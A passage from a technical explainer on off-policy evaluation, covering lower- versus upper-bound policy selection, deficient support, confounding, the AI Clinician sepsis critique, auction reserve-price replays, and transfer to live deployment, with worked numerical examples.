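This proportion is one half for two actions, but more than 99% when five of ten actions have unlimited data. It compares limits, not actual regret, but choosing by lower bound was also the best method on nearly all problems in the simulations with many actions. The simulations chose the well-tested actions at random, whereas a company that has deliberately tested only its weakest ideas would have a log of the second kind.

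Xiao and colleagues also prove that no method is close to the best on every problem. For any method, there are problems where its regret is arbitrarily many times that of another method with good worst-case performance. But if the analyst measures regret relative to how hard it is to estimate the best action's value, choosing by lower bound is nearly optimal, whereas choosing by upper bound or by estimate can be far worse. They regard this as a description of when pessimism helps, not a proof that it is always right.

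In the first log, a gate removes most of the danger of ranking by upper bound. If the threshold is a click rate of 5%, only the good headline passes, so there is nothing else to rank. In the second log, no headline passes and the site keeps its baseline. The gate therefore already applies pessimism where it matters most, but it also prevents the site from using upper bounds to find the good headline when there is little data.

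### Overestimates do more harm

Even with equal amounts of data, overestimating a bad rule can do more harm than underestimating the best one. Suppose the best rule saves €60 a month, another saves €50, and a third loses €40. If the estimate for the best rule is €110 too low, the shop picks the second rule and saves €10 a month less than it could have. If the estimate for the third rule is €110 too high, it comes to €70, so the shop picks that rule and ends up €100 a month worse off than with the best one.

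Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, turn this into a general limit. If the shop chooses by estimate, its regret is at most

min over π of {[G(π\*) − G(π)] + [G(π) − Ĝ(π)]} + max over π of {Ĝ(π) − G(π)}.

The first part is small if at least one good policy's value is not badly underestimated from the log, while the second is small only if no policy's value is badly overestimated. Adding candidates makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder.

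Their remedy is to subtract a fraction a of each policy's radius from its estimate. In the notation used here, the limit becomes

min over π of {[G(π\*) − G(π)] + (1 + a) × r(π)} + (1 − a) × (largest radius).

Setting a = 0 means choosing by estimate, and a = 1 means choosing by lower bound, which removes the largest radius from the limit. Buckman and colleagues note that the best value of a is generally between 0 and 1. If all the radii are similar, the limit hardly depends on a, which fits the earlier result that the choices coincide when the radii are equal.

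They expect overestimates to be a serious problem because there are usually many bad policies and few good ones, and most differ too much from the logging policy to be evaluated accurately from the log. An analyst who picks the policy with the highest estimate will probably pick a bad one whose value is overestimated. This argument for pessimism is strong in a search over millions of policies but weaker for a few survivors of a gate. If the coverage event holds, every survivor meets the threshold, so an overestimate can only make the shop choose a survivor that isn't the best.

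Jiang and Xie describe a related method that maximises the worst-case gain over a reference policy instead of the worst-case value. The chosen policy is then never worse than the reference, provided the analyst's set of possible models of the world includes the true one. This is the same kind of guarantee as the gate's, and it does not identify which of several safe policies has the most potential.

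### Estimates that favour the worse policy

Choosing by estimate can go wrong more than half the time, even when every estimate is unbiased. Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, call a selection method unfair if it is more likely to pick a worse policy than the best one. (Importance sampling is another name for importance weighting.)

Their first example is a row of ten positions. At each step, a policy can move right or return to the start. Returning earns 1 point, moving right earns nothing, and trying to move right from the last position earns 10 points. A short-sighted policy returns to the start 99% of the time, and a far-sighted one moves right 99% of the time. Over 200 steps, the far-sighted policy earns almost nine times as much.

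The log comes from a policy that chose its moves by coin toss. The two candidates are equally different from it, so their importance weights have the same distribution. Yet with 1,000 recorded sequences, the short-sighted policy gets the higher estimate about 60% of the time under plain weighting and about 95% under self-normalised weighting. The coin-toss policy rarely moves right enough times in a row to collect the large rewards but often collects the small ones, so the sequences that would raise the far-sighted policy's estimate are usually missing from the log. A person could easily see from the records that the last position gives 10 points, and a simple model fitted to them would easily pick this up.

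Importance weighting can also favour policies that do well only in short sequences. In Doroudi and colleagues' second example, half the sequences last 2 steps and half last 80. Policy X earns a point on 99% of steps in short sequences and 1% of steps in long ones, and policy Y does the reverse. Y earns about 39.6 points per sequence on average and X about 1.4. But the median estimate from plain weighting was 0.98 for X and 0.01 for Y, because hardly any long sequence in the log resembled what Y would do. This matters for systems such as chatbots and educational games, where a bad policy may cause users to leave early.

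In both examples, elimination with valid intervals would drop the better policy only with the stated error probability. The intervals would be very wide, so the shop would probably keep both policies and learn that the log cannot separate them. Choosing by estimate hides this uncertainty because it always produces a winner.

Doroudi and colleagues also show that unfairness can arise without any weighting. Suppose one rule always saves €40 a month, while another saves €100 with probability 0.45 and nothing otherwise. The second saves €45 on average but would lose a one-month comparison 55% of the time. More data would correct this, but it could take a long time when savings are large and rare.

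### Choosing what to test live

A shortlist for a live test only has to contain one good policy. Uncertainty about a policy's gain is a reason to test it, so upper bounds are more useful for choosing the shortlist than for deciding what to launch.

Suppose the test is accurate enough to find the best policy on the shortlist. If the coverage event holds, that policy's gain is at least the highest lower bound on the list, and no policy left off the list can have a gain above its own upper bound. The regret after the test is therefore at most

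(highest U off the list) − (highest L on the list),

or zero if this is negative. If the list includes every policy that elimination has kept, the regret is zero.

If the shop sets τ at zero for a live test, A, B and C all pass, but it may be able to test only two of them. The limits for all three are as follows.

| How the shop picks two | Shortlist | Left out | Limit on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
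| Highest upper bounds | C and B | A | 0.12 − 0.03 = 0.09 |
| Highest estimates | C and A | B | 0.15 − 0.08 = 0.07 |
| Highest lower bounds | A and B | C | 0.23 − 0.08 = 0.15 |

Choosing by lower bound gives the worst shortlist here because it leaves out C, which has the most potential. Choosing only by upper bound leaves out A, the safest option if B and C disappoint. The best shortlist is A and C, which have the highest lower bound and the highest upper bound respectively. In general, the shop can include the policy with the highest lower bound and fill the other places by upper bound, then check whether filling every place by upper bound would give a smaller limit.

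This calculation ignores what happens to users during the test. Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation*, propose a measure that includes it, called SharpeRatio@k after a ratio that investors use to compare return with risk. It scores an estimator by the k policies that the estimator ranks highest:

SharpeRatio@k = (best true value among the k − value of the logging policy) / (standard deviation of the k true values).

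In one example, two estimators score the same on the older measures of mean squared error, rank correlation with the true values and regret for the top choice. One underestimates the value of some good policies, while the other overestimates some bad ones and so ranks them in its top three. SharpeRatio@k gives the first a higher score because its shortlist exposes users to less risk.

Kiyohara and colleagues compared five estimators on seven simulated control tasks, with ten candidate policies and ten repetitions for each task. The best estimator by SharpeRatio@5 differed from the best by rank correlation in 36 of the 70 trials, from the best by mean squared error in 42, and from the best by regret in 59. On the hill-climbing car task, an estimator that ranked well on both mean squared error and regret had the worst shortlists for k above 3.

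These disagreements show that accurate estimates don't guarantee good shortlists, but not that SharpeRatio@k is the right way to measure a shortlist. Its standard deviation term penalises high values as well as low ones. If the logging policy has a value of 10, a shortlist with values 20 and 11 scores 10/4.5, or about 2.2, while one with values 12 and 11 scores 2/0.5 = 4. The second scores higher even though the first has a much better top policy and neither contains a harmful one. The measure also requires the policies' true values, so the shop could use it to compare estimators in a simulator but not to choose among untested rules.

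Upper bounds can also decide how to divide a budget of live trials once testing has begun. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, study policies that keep improving with live practice. The best policy at the start may not be the best at the end, so they rank policies by an upper bound on future performance. After each round of practice and evaluation, they fit a straight line to a policy's recent scores, extend the line a few rounds ahead and calculate a prediction interval around it. The next round goes to the policy with the smallest value of

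(best score so far − forecast) / (width of the prediction interval).

If the best score so far is 80, a policy with a forecast of 70 and a width of 5 gets a value of 2. A policy with a forecast of 50 and a width of 20 gets 1.5. The second policy gets the next round because its value is smaller, despite its lower forecast.

Bozkurt and colleagues tested this on 23 datasets from simulated robotics and control tasks, with 16 candidate policies each. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the best result possible with perfect foresight, their method averaged 82.3. Spending the whole budget on one randomly chosen policy scored 64.3, and dividing it equally among all the policies scored 63.1. Picking the best initial policy without further training scored 28.6.

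The method struggled when policies showed no improvement for a long time at the start, because it could not forecast later gains from their early scores. It averaged 53.6 on a four-legged walking task, which was still better than the alternatives. Bozkurt and colleagues considered off-policy estimates too inaccurate to use as starting values, so their results do not show whether upper bounds from logged data would help to allocate the first trials.

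Their score also counts only the best policy found by the end, so a simulated robot can fall over hundreds of times along the way without lowering it. But a shop pays for every month it spends testing a poor ordering rule.

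## When the log cannot support the comparison

A larger log narrows the confidence interval, but the interval can narrow around a wrong value if the log contains none of the candidate's actions or omits the reasons for the logged choices.

### Actions that nobody took

Support is the condition that the log contains the actions a candidate would take, in the situations where it would take them. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) defines it exactly. The logging policy μ has full support for a candidate π if, for every situation x and action a,

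π(a | x) > 0 implies μ(a | x) > 0.

The condition has to hold in each situation separately. The shop may have emailed thousands of discounts and still have no support for sending one to a regular customer.

Suppose the shop sends the discount to 80% of new customers, as before, but now sends every regular customer free delivery. The two groups are equally large, and the candidate sends everyone the discount. New customers spend €10 on average with a discount. If regular customers would spend v, the candidate's value is

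V = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × v.

No record in the log depends on v, so the shop would collect the same log whether v was €0 or €100. No method could tell the two cases apart, however many records the shop collected. Statisticians call such a value "not identified". If average spending must lie between €0 and €100, we can conclude from the log only that the candidate's value is between €5 and €55.

The usual estimators still produce a single number. Suppose v is €30, so the true value is €20, and new customers' spending has a standard deviation of €5. With 10,000 records, plain weighting gives a 95% normal interval of about €4.86 to €5.14, and self-normalised weighting gives about €9.85 to €10.15. Plain weighting treats every unsupported action as if it earned nothing, so its bias depends on the expected reward of those actions, as *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits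 with Deficient Support* (2021) notes. Here that expected reward is 0.5 × 30 = €15. Self-normalised weighting in effect assumes that regular customers would spend as much as new ones.

The error from plain weighting, like the error from clipping, is safe for a gate when rewards are positive but dangerous when they are costs. Suppose complaints about discounts cost €1 per new customer and €6 per regular customer, and complaints under the current policy cost €2 per customer. The candidate would cost €3.50 per customer, but plain weighting estimates €0.50. The gate would therefore use an estimated saving of €1.50 per customer for a policy that would increase costs by that amount.

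An analyst who knows both policies can check for this problem directly. For each logged situation, she adds up the candidate's probabilities for actions the logging policy never takes there, then averages the totals. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* calls this average the support divergence, and here it is 0.5. A rougher check is the average importance weight, which should be close to 1 but is about 0.5 in this log. This rougher check doesn't help with long sequences because the average weight varies too much.

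The current policy earns €17.70 per customer, so the candidate is better only if regular customers would spend more than €25.40 with a discount. The manager may have good reason to believe they would, but she would be relying on her judgement and not on the log. She could instead test a smaller change that the log does support, sending the discount to all new customers and free delivery to all regular ones. That would gain 30 cents per customer. To learn about the full candidate, she could send discounts to a random 5% of regular customers. This would restore support, although each of those records would have a weight of 20.

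Strict rules leave the largest gaps because they take only one action in each situation. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) uses the fact that a rule may take different actions in nearly identical situations. If the shop sent discounts only to customers with a loyalty score of 50 or more, customers scoring 49 and 51 would be much alike but receive different emails. The method averages each action's probability over a shrinking neighbourhood around a situation, and compares two actions where both averages are above zero. This comparison shows the discount's effect near a score of 50. To apply it to a customer with a score of 90, the shop would have to assume a similar effect there.

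### A few records with most of the weight

The logging policy may take an action so rarely that only a few records support the estimate for the candidate. The effective sample size, (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ², detects this. It is n when all n weights are the same and drops to nearly 1 when one record has almost all the weight.

Medical studies often have very small effective sample sizes because treatment involves many successive decisions. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, evaluated a learned policy for treating sepsis. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* evaluated one for dosing a sedative, using two groups of patients. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke. *Evaluable Language-Model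 Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) included a sepsis policy learned by a neural network.

| Evaluation | Patients | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, Gottesman and colleagues | 3,855 | 25 |
| Sedative, original patients | 2,531 | 3 |
| Sedative, patients from elsewhere | 274 | 8 |
| Stroke, Rhee | 44,894 | about 94 |
| Sepsis, neural-network policy | 500 | 1.0 |

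Gottesman and colleagues counted the patients with a weight above zero, and the formula's result never exceeds that count. In the last row, a single patient accounted for 499.9 of the total weight of 500. The researchers had capped the ratio for each decision at 20, but the product of several capped ratios can still be very large.

The patients who remain may also be unusual. In Gottesman and colleagues' data, the 25 matching patients stayed for 3.7 four-hour steps on average, compared with 13 for all patients, because a short stay gives the doctors' treatment fewer chances to differ from the policy's. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients. The researchers therefore recommend evaluating policies close to current practice and policies that allow more than one treatment in each state.

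An estimate can be unsound even when the effective sample size is large. In the shop's log with no discounts for regular customers, about 4,000 of the 10,000 records have a weight of 1.25 and the rest have a weight of zero. The effective sample size is therefore about 4,000, but the log contains no information about half of the candidate's decisions.

The formula also cannot account for large weights that happen to be missing from the log. In the earlier website example, one record in 10,000 has a weight of 100 and about half have a weight of 2. A log of 5,000 records has a 61% chance of containing no weight of 100, in which case its effective size is about 2,475. If one such record appears, the effective size falls to about 1,280, so the log that lacks the rare situation looks better by this measure.

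### Wrong propensities and hidden causes

If nobody recorded the propensities, the analyst has to estimate them. The shop's original email policy sent the discount to 80% of new customers and 20% of regular ones. If the analyst estimates the chance for regular customers at 25%, she gives their records a weight of 4 instead of 5. The candidate's estimated value then falls from €20 to €17, and its true gain of €1.90 appears as a loss of €1.10.

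Suppose instead that the log doesn't record which customers are new. Half of all customers received a discount, so the analyst sets every propensity to 0.5 and gives every discount a weight of 2. The average weight is 1 and the effective size is half the log, so neither check shows a problem. But the estimate is €14, which is €6 too low.

Hidden confounding occurs when an unrecorded factor influences both the action and the reward. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can verify that a log includes every such factor, so the analyst has to ask people who know how the decisions were made. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* notes that the assumption of no unmeasured confounding is rarely true in sepsis treatment, partly because a doctor's overall impression of a patient never enters the record.

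Sensitivity analysis replaces the single estimate with a range. The analyst assumes a limit on how strongly hidden factors could have influenced the logged choices, then finds the lowest and highest values that this limit allows. As Steier explains, the estimate is trustworthy despite the confounding if the range is narrow, but more data is needed if it is wide.

*Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) sets the limit with a number Γ of at least 1. Let p be the propensity given the recorded situation, and q the propensity given the hidden factor as well. The assumption is that

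1/Γ ≤ [q/(1 − q)] / [p/(1 − p)] ≤ Γ.

A Γ of 1 means that hidden factors had no influence on the choice. A Γ of 2 means that they could at most double or halve the odds of an action. It follows that

p + (1 − p)/Γ ≤ p/q ≤ p + (1 − p)Γ.

In the email example, p is 0.5 and the hidden customer type changes q to 0.8 or 0.2, so the odds change from 1 to either 4 or 1/4. The smallest Γ that allows this is 4, which means the correct weight for each discount record lies between 1.25 and 5.

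The weights must average 1 over the whole log, which rules out most of the €8.75 to €35 range given by taking the lowest or highest weight for every record. The ranges in the next table are calculated with this constraint and for an unlimited log, so they contain no sampling error.

| Γ | Lowest value (€) | Highest value (€) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.00 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 13.00 | 16.00 |
| 3 | 12.67 | 18.00 |
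| 4 | 12.50 | 20.00 |

The true value of €20 is at the top of the last range. Since the current policy earns €18.10, a gate that uses the lowest value in the range would reject this candidate at every Γ. For a candidate that passes at Γ = 1, the analyst can report the largest Γ at which it would still pass.

The log cannot determine Γ, but a recorded variable can give a sense of its scale. If the shop had recorded each customer's type, the analyst could leave it out of the analysis and see that this one variable changes the odds fourfold. She would then need a good reason to assume a Γ of only 1.2 for everything unrecorded.

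The ranges are much wider for sequences of decisions. With a propensity of 0.5 at each step and a Γ of only 1.5, the correct weight for 13 steps could be anywhere from 0.09 to 18 times the assumed one. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) concludes that evaluation is almost always unreliable if this much confounding can occur at every step, and adds that an analyst who relies on it can select a poor policy. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, avoid multiplying the weights by working with how often each policy visits each state. Their bounds approach the narrowest range that the data and the assumed limit allow, but finding the bounds is a difficult optimisation problem, which Kallus and Zhou solve approximately.

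These bounds do not account for confounding in the reward. In Rhee's study, the reward depended on how disabled a patient was three months after a stroke, which largely reflects how severe the stroke was. Under one version of the reward, the learned policy scored 0.0101 higher than the doctors (p = 0.0002), on a scale where the best outcome and death are about 1.4 points apart. A sensitivity analysis suggested that only a very strong hidden factor could explain this gain. Rhee then predicted each patient's outcome from their condition at admission and rewarded only the difference from that prediction. The gain fell to 0.0025 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

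Such a correction could also remove part of a real treatment effect. Rhee estimates that loss at 27% at most. A loss of that size would have left a gain of about 0.0074, so it does not explain most of the fall.

### The AI Clinician

Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about the doses. In October 2018, Matthieu Komorowski, Leo Celi and three co-authors published *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Their policy chose one of 25 combinations of the two treatments every four hours. They grouped patients' measurements into 750 states and set the reward at +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died.

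The researchers built 500 versions of the policy, each from a random 80% of 17,083 admissions at a Boston hospital, and evaluated each on the remaining 20% with self-normalised weighting and the bootstrap. They picked the version with the highest 95% lower confidence bound. With enough versions, that bound was above the highest 95% upper bound for the doctors' own policy. Jagerman and colleagues use the same strict comparison.

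They then tested the chosen version on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. The median bootstrap estimate was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the doctors. Half of the bootstrap estimates for the AI policy were between 84.3 and 87.7.

Testing on different hospitals guarded well against the winner's curse, which would otherwise have inflated the best of 500 lower bounds, but it did not solve the problem of support. The learned policy recommended a single treatment in each state, so most patients would have had a weight of zero. To avoid this, the researchers evaluated a softened version that followed the recommendation 99% of the time and chose any of the other 24 treatments 1% of the time. If the other treatments share that 1% equally, a single disagreement makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller, other things being equal. Softening therefore gives every patient some weight,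 but a few patients can still determine the result.

The comparison also depended on the estimated propensities. The researchers kept the AI policy fixed and recalculated the doctors' policy from 500 different groupings of patients into states. The AI policy's lower bound was above the doctors' upper bound in only 66.4% of the groupings.

The size of the estimated benefit is another reason for doubt. If we ignore the model's small discount on later outcomes, a value of 84.5 corresponds to a death rate of about 8%. The actual rate at those hospitals was 16.4%, so a policy that only adjusts two familiar treatments would have to prevent about half of all deaths.

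Gottesman and colleagues, including Komorowski, Celi and a third AI Clinician author, had published their warnings a few months earlier. They used sepsis records from the same Boston database and also grouped them into 750 states. Their learned policy had a model-based estimated value of around 70, but a policy that saved every patient would have scored only about 50 with stays of average length. Under one form of self-normalised weighting, a policy of giving no treatment had the best estimate.

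Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out the same anomaly in the AI Clinician's published results. In most of the 500 versions, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors.

Suppose 80% of patients are mildly ill and receive no drugs, and 5% of them die. Doctors treat all the severely ill patients, and 50% of those die, so the overall death rate is 14%. An analyst who evaluates a no-drug policy keeps only the untreated patients, so self-normalised weighting gives a death rate of 5%. If 90% of severely ill patients would die without drugs, the policy's true death rate is 22%. A larger log would only narrow the interval around 5%, and the gate would pass a policy that raises the death rate from 14% to 22%.

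Jeter and colleagues argued that the AI policy benefited in a similar way. When a very sick patient died despite treatment, the death counted against the doctors but hardly counted against the AI policy if it would have recommended something else. They also built their own version of the system from the data of 5,366 patients and showed a case in which it recommended no treatment during hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

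Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, agreed that the no-drug estimate was high because it used only the healthiest patients. They denied that the same selection explained the AI policy's score, because that policy recommended higher vasopressor doses on average than the doctors gave. The policy also avoided rare treatments. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients in the training data had received the treatment it recommended.

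This reply shows that the policy had not learned to do nothing. It does not show that the heavily weighted patients were typical, because a patient's treatment has to match the policy at every step, not just in one state. Even if doctors agreed with the AI policy half the time, independently at each step, only one patient in 16,384 would match for 14 steps, roughly the average length in the data. The reply's objection to using the re-created system as evidence about the original is stronger. The re-created system used a different model, one-hour steps and only patients who had received both treatments, and a single patient's chart is weak evidence.

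The 2018 paper also cited as evidence that patients whose doses were close to the AI policy's recommendations had the lowest death rate. Gottesman and colleagues had already found the same U-shaped pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and most of the dose categories were so low that nearly any policy's recommendations were close to zero on the chart's scale. *Precision medicine in sepsis* makes the same point about the AI Clinician's result and calls for randomised comparisons before doctors follow any such recommendation.

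Grouping the data into four-hour steps can create confounding even when the hospital recorded everything. Jeter and colleagues describe a patient whose blood pressure falls and recovers after a dose of vasopressor, all within one step. The averaged record may then show a drug given to someone with normal blood pressure. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* found in a simulated trial that policies trained on such fixed steps perform poorly when timing is irregular. Standard evaluation on data grouped the same way cannot detect this weakness.

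In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues said the system was far from ready to direct treatment. Their bounds accounted for variation between samples of patients, but the main uncertainty was what would have happened if doctors had followed the system's recommendations for patients they treated differently.

### Reserve prices and thin support

Shekhar and Howard build checks for support into the selection procedure. Their advertising study replays each logged sale under a new reserve price. If the top bid reaches the new reserve, the sale brings in the higher of that reserve and the logged payment. Otherwise it brings in nothing. The lift is the relative change in average revenue. The main log has 53.3 million auctions. The 19 policies include the current reserves, across-the-board increases and rules that raise low reserves to a set level.

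The procedure puts each policy into one of three groups:

- Certified policies have a positive lower bound and pass the checks for support and for harm to particular groups.
- Dominated policies have an upper bound below the leading policy's lower bound.
- Unresolved policies do not have enough evidence for either label.

The study certified one policy, left one unresolved and found 17 dominated, which reduced 19 policies to a shortlist of two. The certified policy had a replayed lift of 47.66%, with a lower bound of 40.71%. The other had a lower bound of 28.57%, so it would easily pass a gate against the current reserves. It was unresolved because the data could not rule out that it was better than the leader.

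The bounds come from normal intervals calculated from daily results, with a Bonferroni correction for 19 policies. But the main log covers only seven days, which is a weak basis for a normal interval. A Student's t interval would use a multiplier of about 4.9 instead of 3.0, which would lower the leader's bound to roughly 36%. That is still far above zero, so the decision doesn't change.

#### Auctions near the threshold

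Two nearby reserve prices lead to different sale outcomes only when the highest bid falls between them. If the reserves are €2.50 and €2.60, a slot with a top bid of €3 sells under both and one with a top bid of €2 sells under neither. Only top bids from €2.50 up to €2.60 show how many sales the higher reserve would lose.

Shekhar and Howard turn this into a lower limit on the data needed. If a share m of n auctions falls in the band between the two reserves, then telling the policies apart with a total error probability of at most δ requires, up to a constant,

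n × m ≥ B² × ln(1/δ) / ε²,

where B is the largest possible effect on one auction and ε is the difference between the policies. The useful sample is n × m, not n. Across all pairs of policies, the median share in the band was 0.046%, or about 24,500 of the 53.3 million auctions. When they counted only auctions with a top bid within one price unit of a candidate's reserve, the median was 225.

Suppose the difference between two policies has a standard deviation of €1 across the auctions in the band. With 24,500 such auctions, the 95% normal radius for the average difference is about 1.3 cents. With 225, it is about 13 cents, so a difference of 10 cents could easily be due to chance.

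The proof assumes that the policies earn the same revenue outside the band, but the replay formula contradicts this. If the top bid is €3 and the logged payment is €2, raising the reserve from €2.50 to €2.60 raises the replayed payment by 10 cents, even though the bid is outside the band. The limit therefore applies only to lost sales, not to the whole difference in revenue. The paper also defines ε over the whole log, but the formula makes sense only if ε is the average difference per auction in the band. When two policies agree on nearly every auction, both their total difference and the noise in estimating it are small.

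#### Proofs and rules of thumb

The shortlist's guarantee follows from simultaneous bounds, as with any elimination by upper bound. Other parts of the procedure are choices that no theorem supports. The main one is a support penalty. For a policy that keeps a share k of the logged sales, Shekhar and Howard calculate

adjusted lower bound = lower bound − λ × (1 − k), with λ = 1.

With λ = 1, a policy that loses 5% of sales has its lower bound cut by five percentage points. The replay already counts those lost sales as zero revenue, and the paper gives no derivation for this value of λ. The penalty cannot make the gate less safe, because a valid lower bound stays valid when a positive amount is subtracted from it, but it can change which policy ranks first.

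A separate check subtracts a penalty that shrinks as more auctions fall near the reserve. Its result depends heavily on how wide a window the analyst chooses.

| Distance from the reserve (price units) | Median auctions in the window | Policies with a positive adjusted bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 | 2 |
| 10 | 6,757 | 10 |
| 200 | 20.82 million | 18 |

No theorem specifies the right width. At the widest setting, the highest adjusted bound is 47.67%, well above the main lower bound of 40.71%, so the figure is a diagnostic, not a confidence bound. Shekhar and Howard prove an error bound for estimates based on auctions near the threshold, but it includes a constant for the influence of more distant auctions, and an analyst would have to assume that constant's value.

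| Part of the study | Basis |
|---|---|
| The best policy that passes the checks stays on the shortlist | Theorem, if the bounds hold simultaneously |
| Dominated policies are worse than the leader | Theorem, under the same condition |
| No harm in segments that nobody checked | Theorem, if the lift changes smoothly between similar segments |
| Intervals from seven daily results | Large-sample approximation |
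| Penalty for lost sales, with λ = 1 | Ad hoc |
| Penalty and window for auctions near the reserve | Ad hoc |

#### What fixed bids leave out

The replay holds bids, participation and advertisers' spending plans fixed. In the later season, the leading rule had a lift of 43.87% and kept 100% of the logged sales. If bids are fixed and every slot still sells, a higher reserve can only raise a payment or leave it unchanged, so the replay could not have shown a loss in that season, whatever advertisers would have done in reality.

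The same reasoning weakens the check for harm to particular groups. Shekhar and Howard examined 44 segments, defined by advertiser, exchange or region, and the smallest lower bound on lift was 29.61%. This is useful evidence that the rule did not lose many sales in any one segment. But the lift measures the platform's revenue, so it counts as a gain when an advertiser pays more for the same slots.

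Advertisers are especially likely to react to the leading rule, which raises the reserve to at least the 75th percentile of earlier positive reserves, but only if the highest bid is at least 100 price units above the current reserve. To apply it, the platform would have to see the highest bid before setting the reserve. Advertisers who noticed that high bids led to higher reserves would have a reason to bid less.

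Shekhar and Howard estimate how large advertisers' reactions would have to be to reverse their ranking. The two shortlisted rules are 12.15 percentage points apart in lift, so the order could reverse if reactions lowered the leader's lift by more than about 6.08 points and raised the other rule's by as much. The log contains no auctions held under either rule, so it cannot show whether reactions of that size are likely.

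## From replayed gains to live gains

A confidence interval from the shop's log applies to the gain a candidate would have had under last year's conditions. But the manager has to decide about next month, when demand may have drifted, customers may react to the new rule, and the rule may affect the chain's other branches. Last year's records may also omit demand that the old rule never met.

### The transfer margin

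The transfer margin is an allowance for how far a candidate's live gain may differ from its gain under the conditions of the log. Its symbol is ξ, which earlier stood for outside inputs. The margin holds if

|G_live(π) − G_log(π)| ≤ ξ for every candidate π under comparison.

If the interval contains the gain under the log's conditions and the margin holds, a candidate with L(π) ≥ ξ satisfies

G_live(π) ≥ G_log(π) − ξ ≥ L(π) − ξ ≥ 0.

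This is why Huang and colleagues set the gate's threshold at ξ. If ξ is €10 a month, the capped rule passes because its lower bound is €20, and it should save at least €10 a month live. The 70% rule fails because its lower bound is €5, which means it could lose up to €5 a month live.

The margin ξ applies to gains rather than costs. If a busy month raises costs by €300 under both the old rule and the new one, the gain stays the same, so ξ need not cover the rise. It does have to cover changes that affect the two rules differently. For example, a capped rule refills the shelf more slowly after a run of surges in demand.

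Eliminating a policy requires a margin of 2ξ, because one policy's gain may rise by ξ while another's falls by ξ. The shop earlier dropped candidate D because its upper bound of 0.07 was below A's lower bound of 0.08. If ξ were above 0.005, the shop would have to keep D.

### Drift and response

Demand can drift for reasons unrelated to the ordering rule, such as new housing nearby. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, a 2025 thesis on intervals and related methods, lists among its limitations that the results may mislead if outcomes shift enough after deployment.

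Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, point out that if conditions can change arbitrarily, a policy's future value could be anything between the best and worst possible outcomes, whatever the log contains. Even slow change can matter. Suppose rewards stay the same, but the probabilities of moving from one state to another change by a total of at most ε between one episode and the next. A policy's value can then change in each episode by up to

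γ × R × ε / (1 − γ)²,

where R is the largest reward and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the limit is 9.9, and the highest possible value is only 100. They also construct a case where the change is as large as the formula allows.

The new rule can change demand. Customers who kept finding the shelf empty may have stopped coming, and a fuller shelf could bring them back. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023) call change from outside the system "passive" and change caused by its actions "active". A replay on recorded demand leaves out active change.

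Advertising replays hold bids fixed and also miss effects that pass through budgets. Shekhar and Howard (2026), in *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence*, describe how higher reserve prices in early auctions could exhaust advertisers' budgets and reduce later bidding. They put each policy through seven yes-or-no checks and recommend a launch only if it passes all of them. Six of the checks can use logged data, including those on whether the gain persists in a later season and how much adverse reaction it could withstand. The seventh requires a live experiment that accounts for such knock-on effects, such as one that switches the whole market between policies from one period to the next.

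The leading reserve-price rule was recommended for online testing. Simpler procedures, such as using only the replay or only the later season, resulted in the same choice of rule but would have led to its launch. The difference arises because the seventh check requires live data, so logged data alone could not lead to a launch, however strong the evidence.

### Interference between units

Interference occurs when the treatment of one unit affects the outcome of another. On the day when twelve customers found the shop's shelf empty, the replay estimated that the holiday rule would have saved €112. If five of those customers bought the product at the chain's other branch, the chain lost only seven sales, and the rule would have saved it €62.

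*Off-policy causal estimation in networks* (2026) explains why an ordinary randomised log does not solve this problem. The effect of treating one unit depends on how many others received the treatment, and a new policy changes that number. A useful estimate therefore needs assumptions about which units affect each other.

*Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (Kim, Byun and Jang, 2026) studies a ride-hailing platform that pays drivers a bonus to serve certain zones. The bonus may draw drivers away from neighbouring zones. The platform wants more trips overall but limits how many trips 46 poorly served zones may lose. Its log comes from periods when each zone received the bonus at random.

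A proposed set of bonus zones may give a zone a share of treated neighbours that the log never contains. With six months of simulated records, only 17% to 19% of the proposals had records with exactly the right shares. For the rest, the analyst has to combine records with similar shares, which introduces a bias. Kim and colleagues subtract an allowance for it:

lower bound = estimate − bias allowance − c × standard error,

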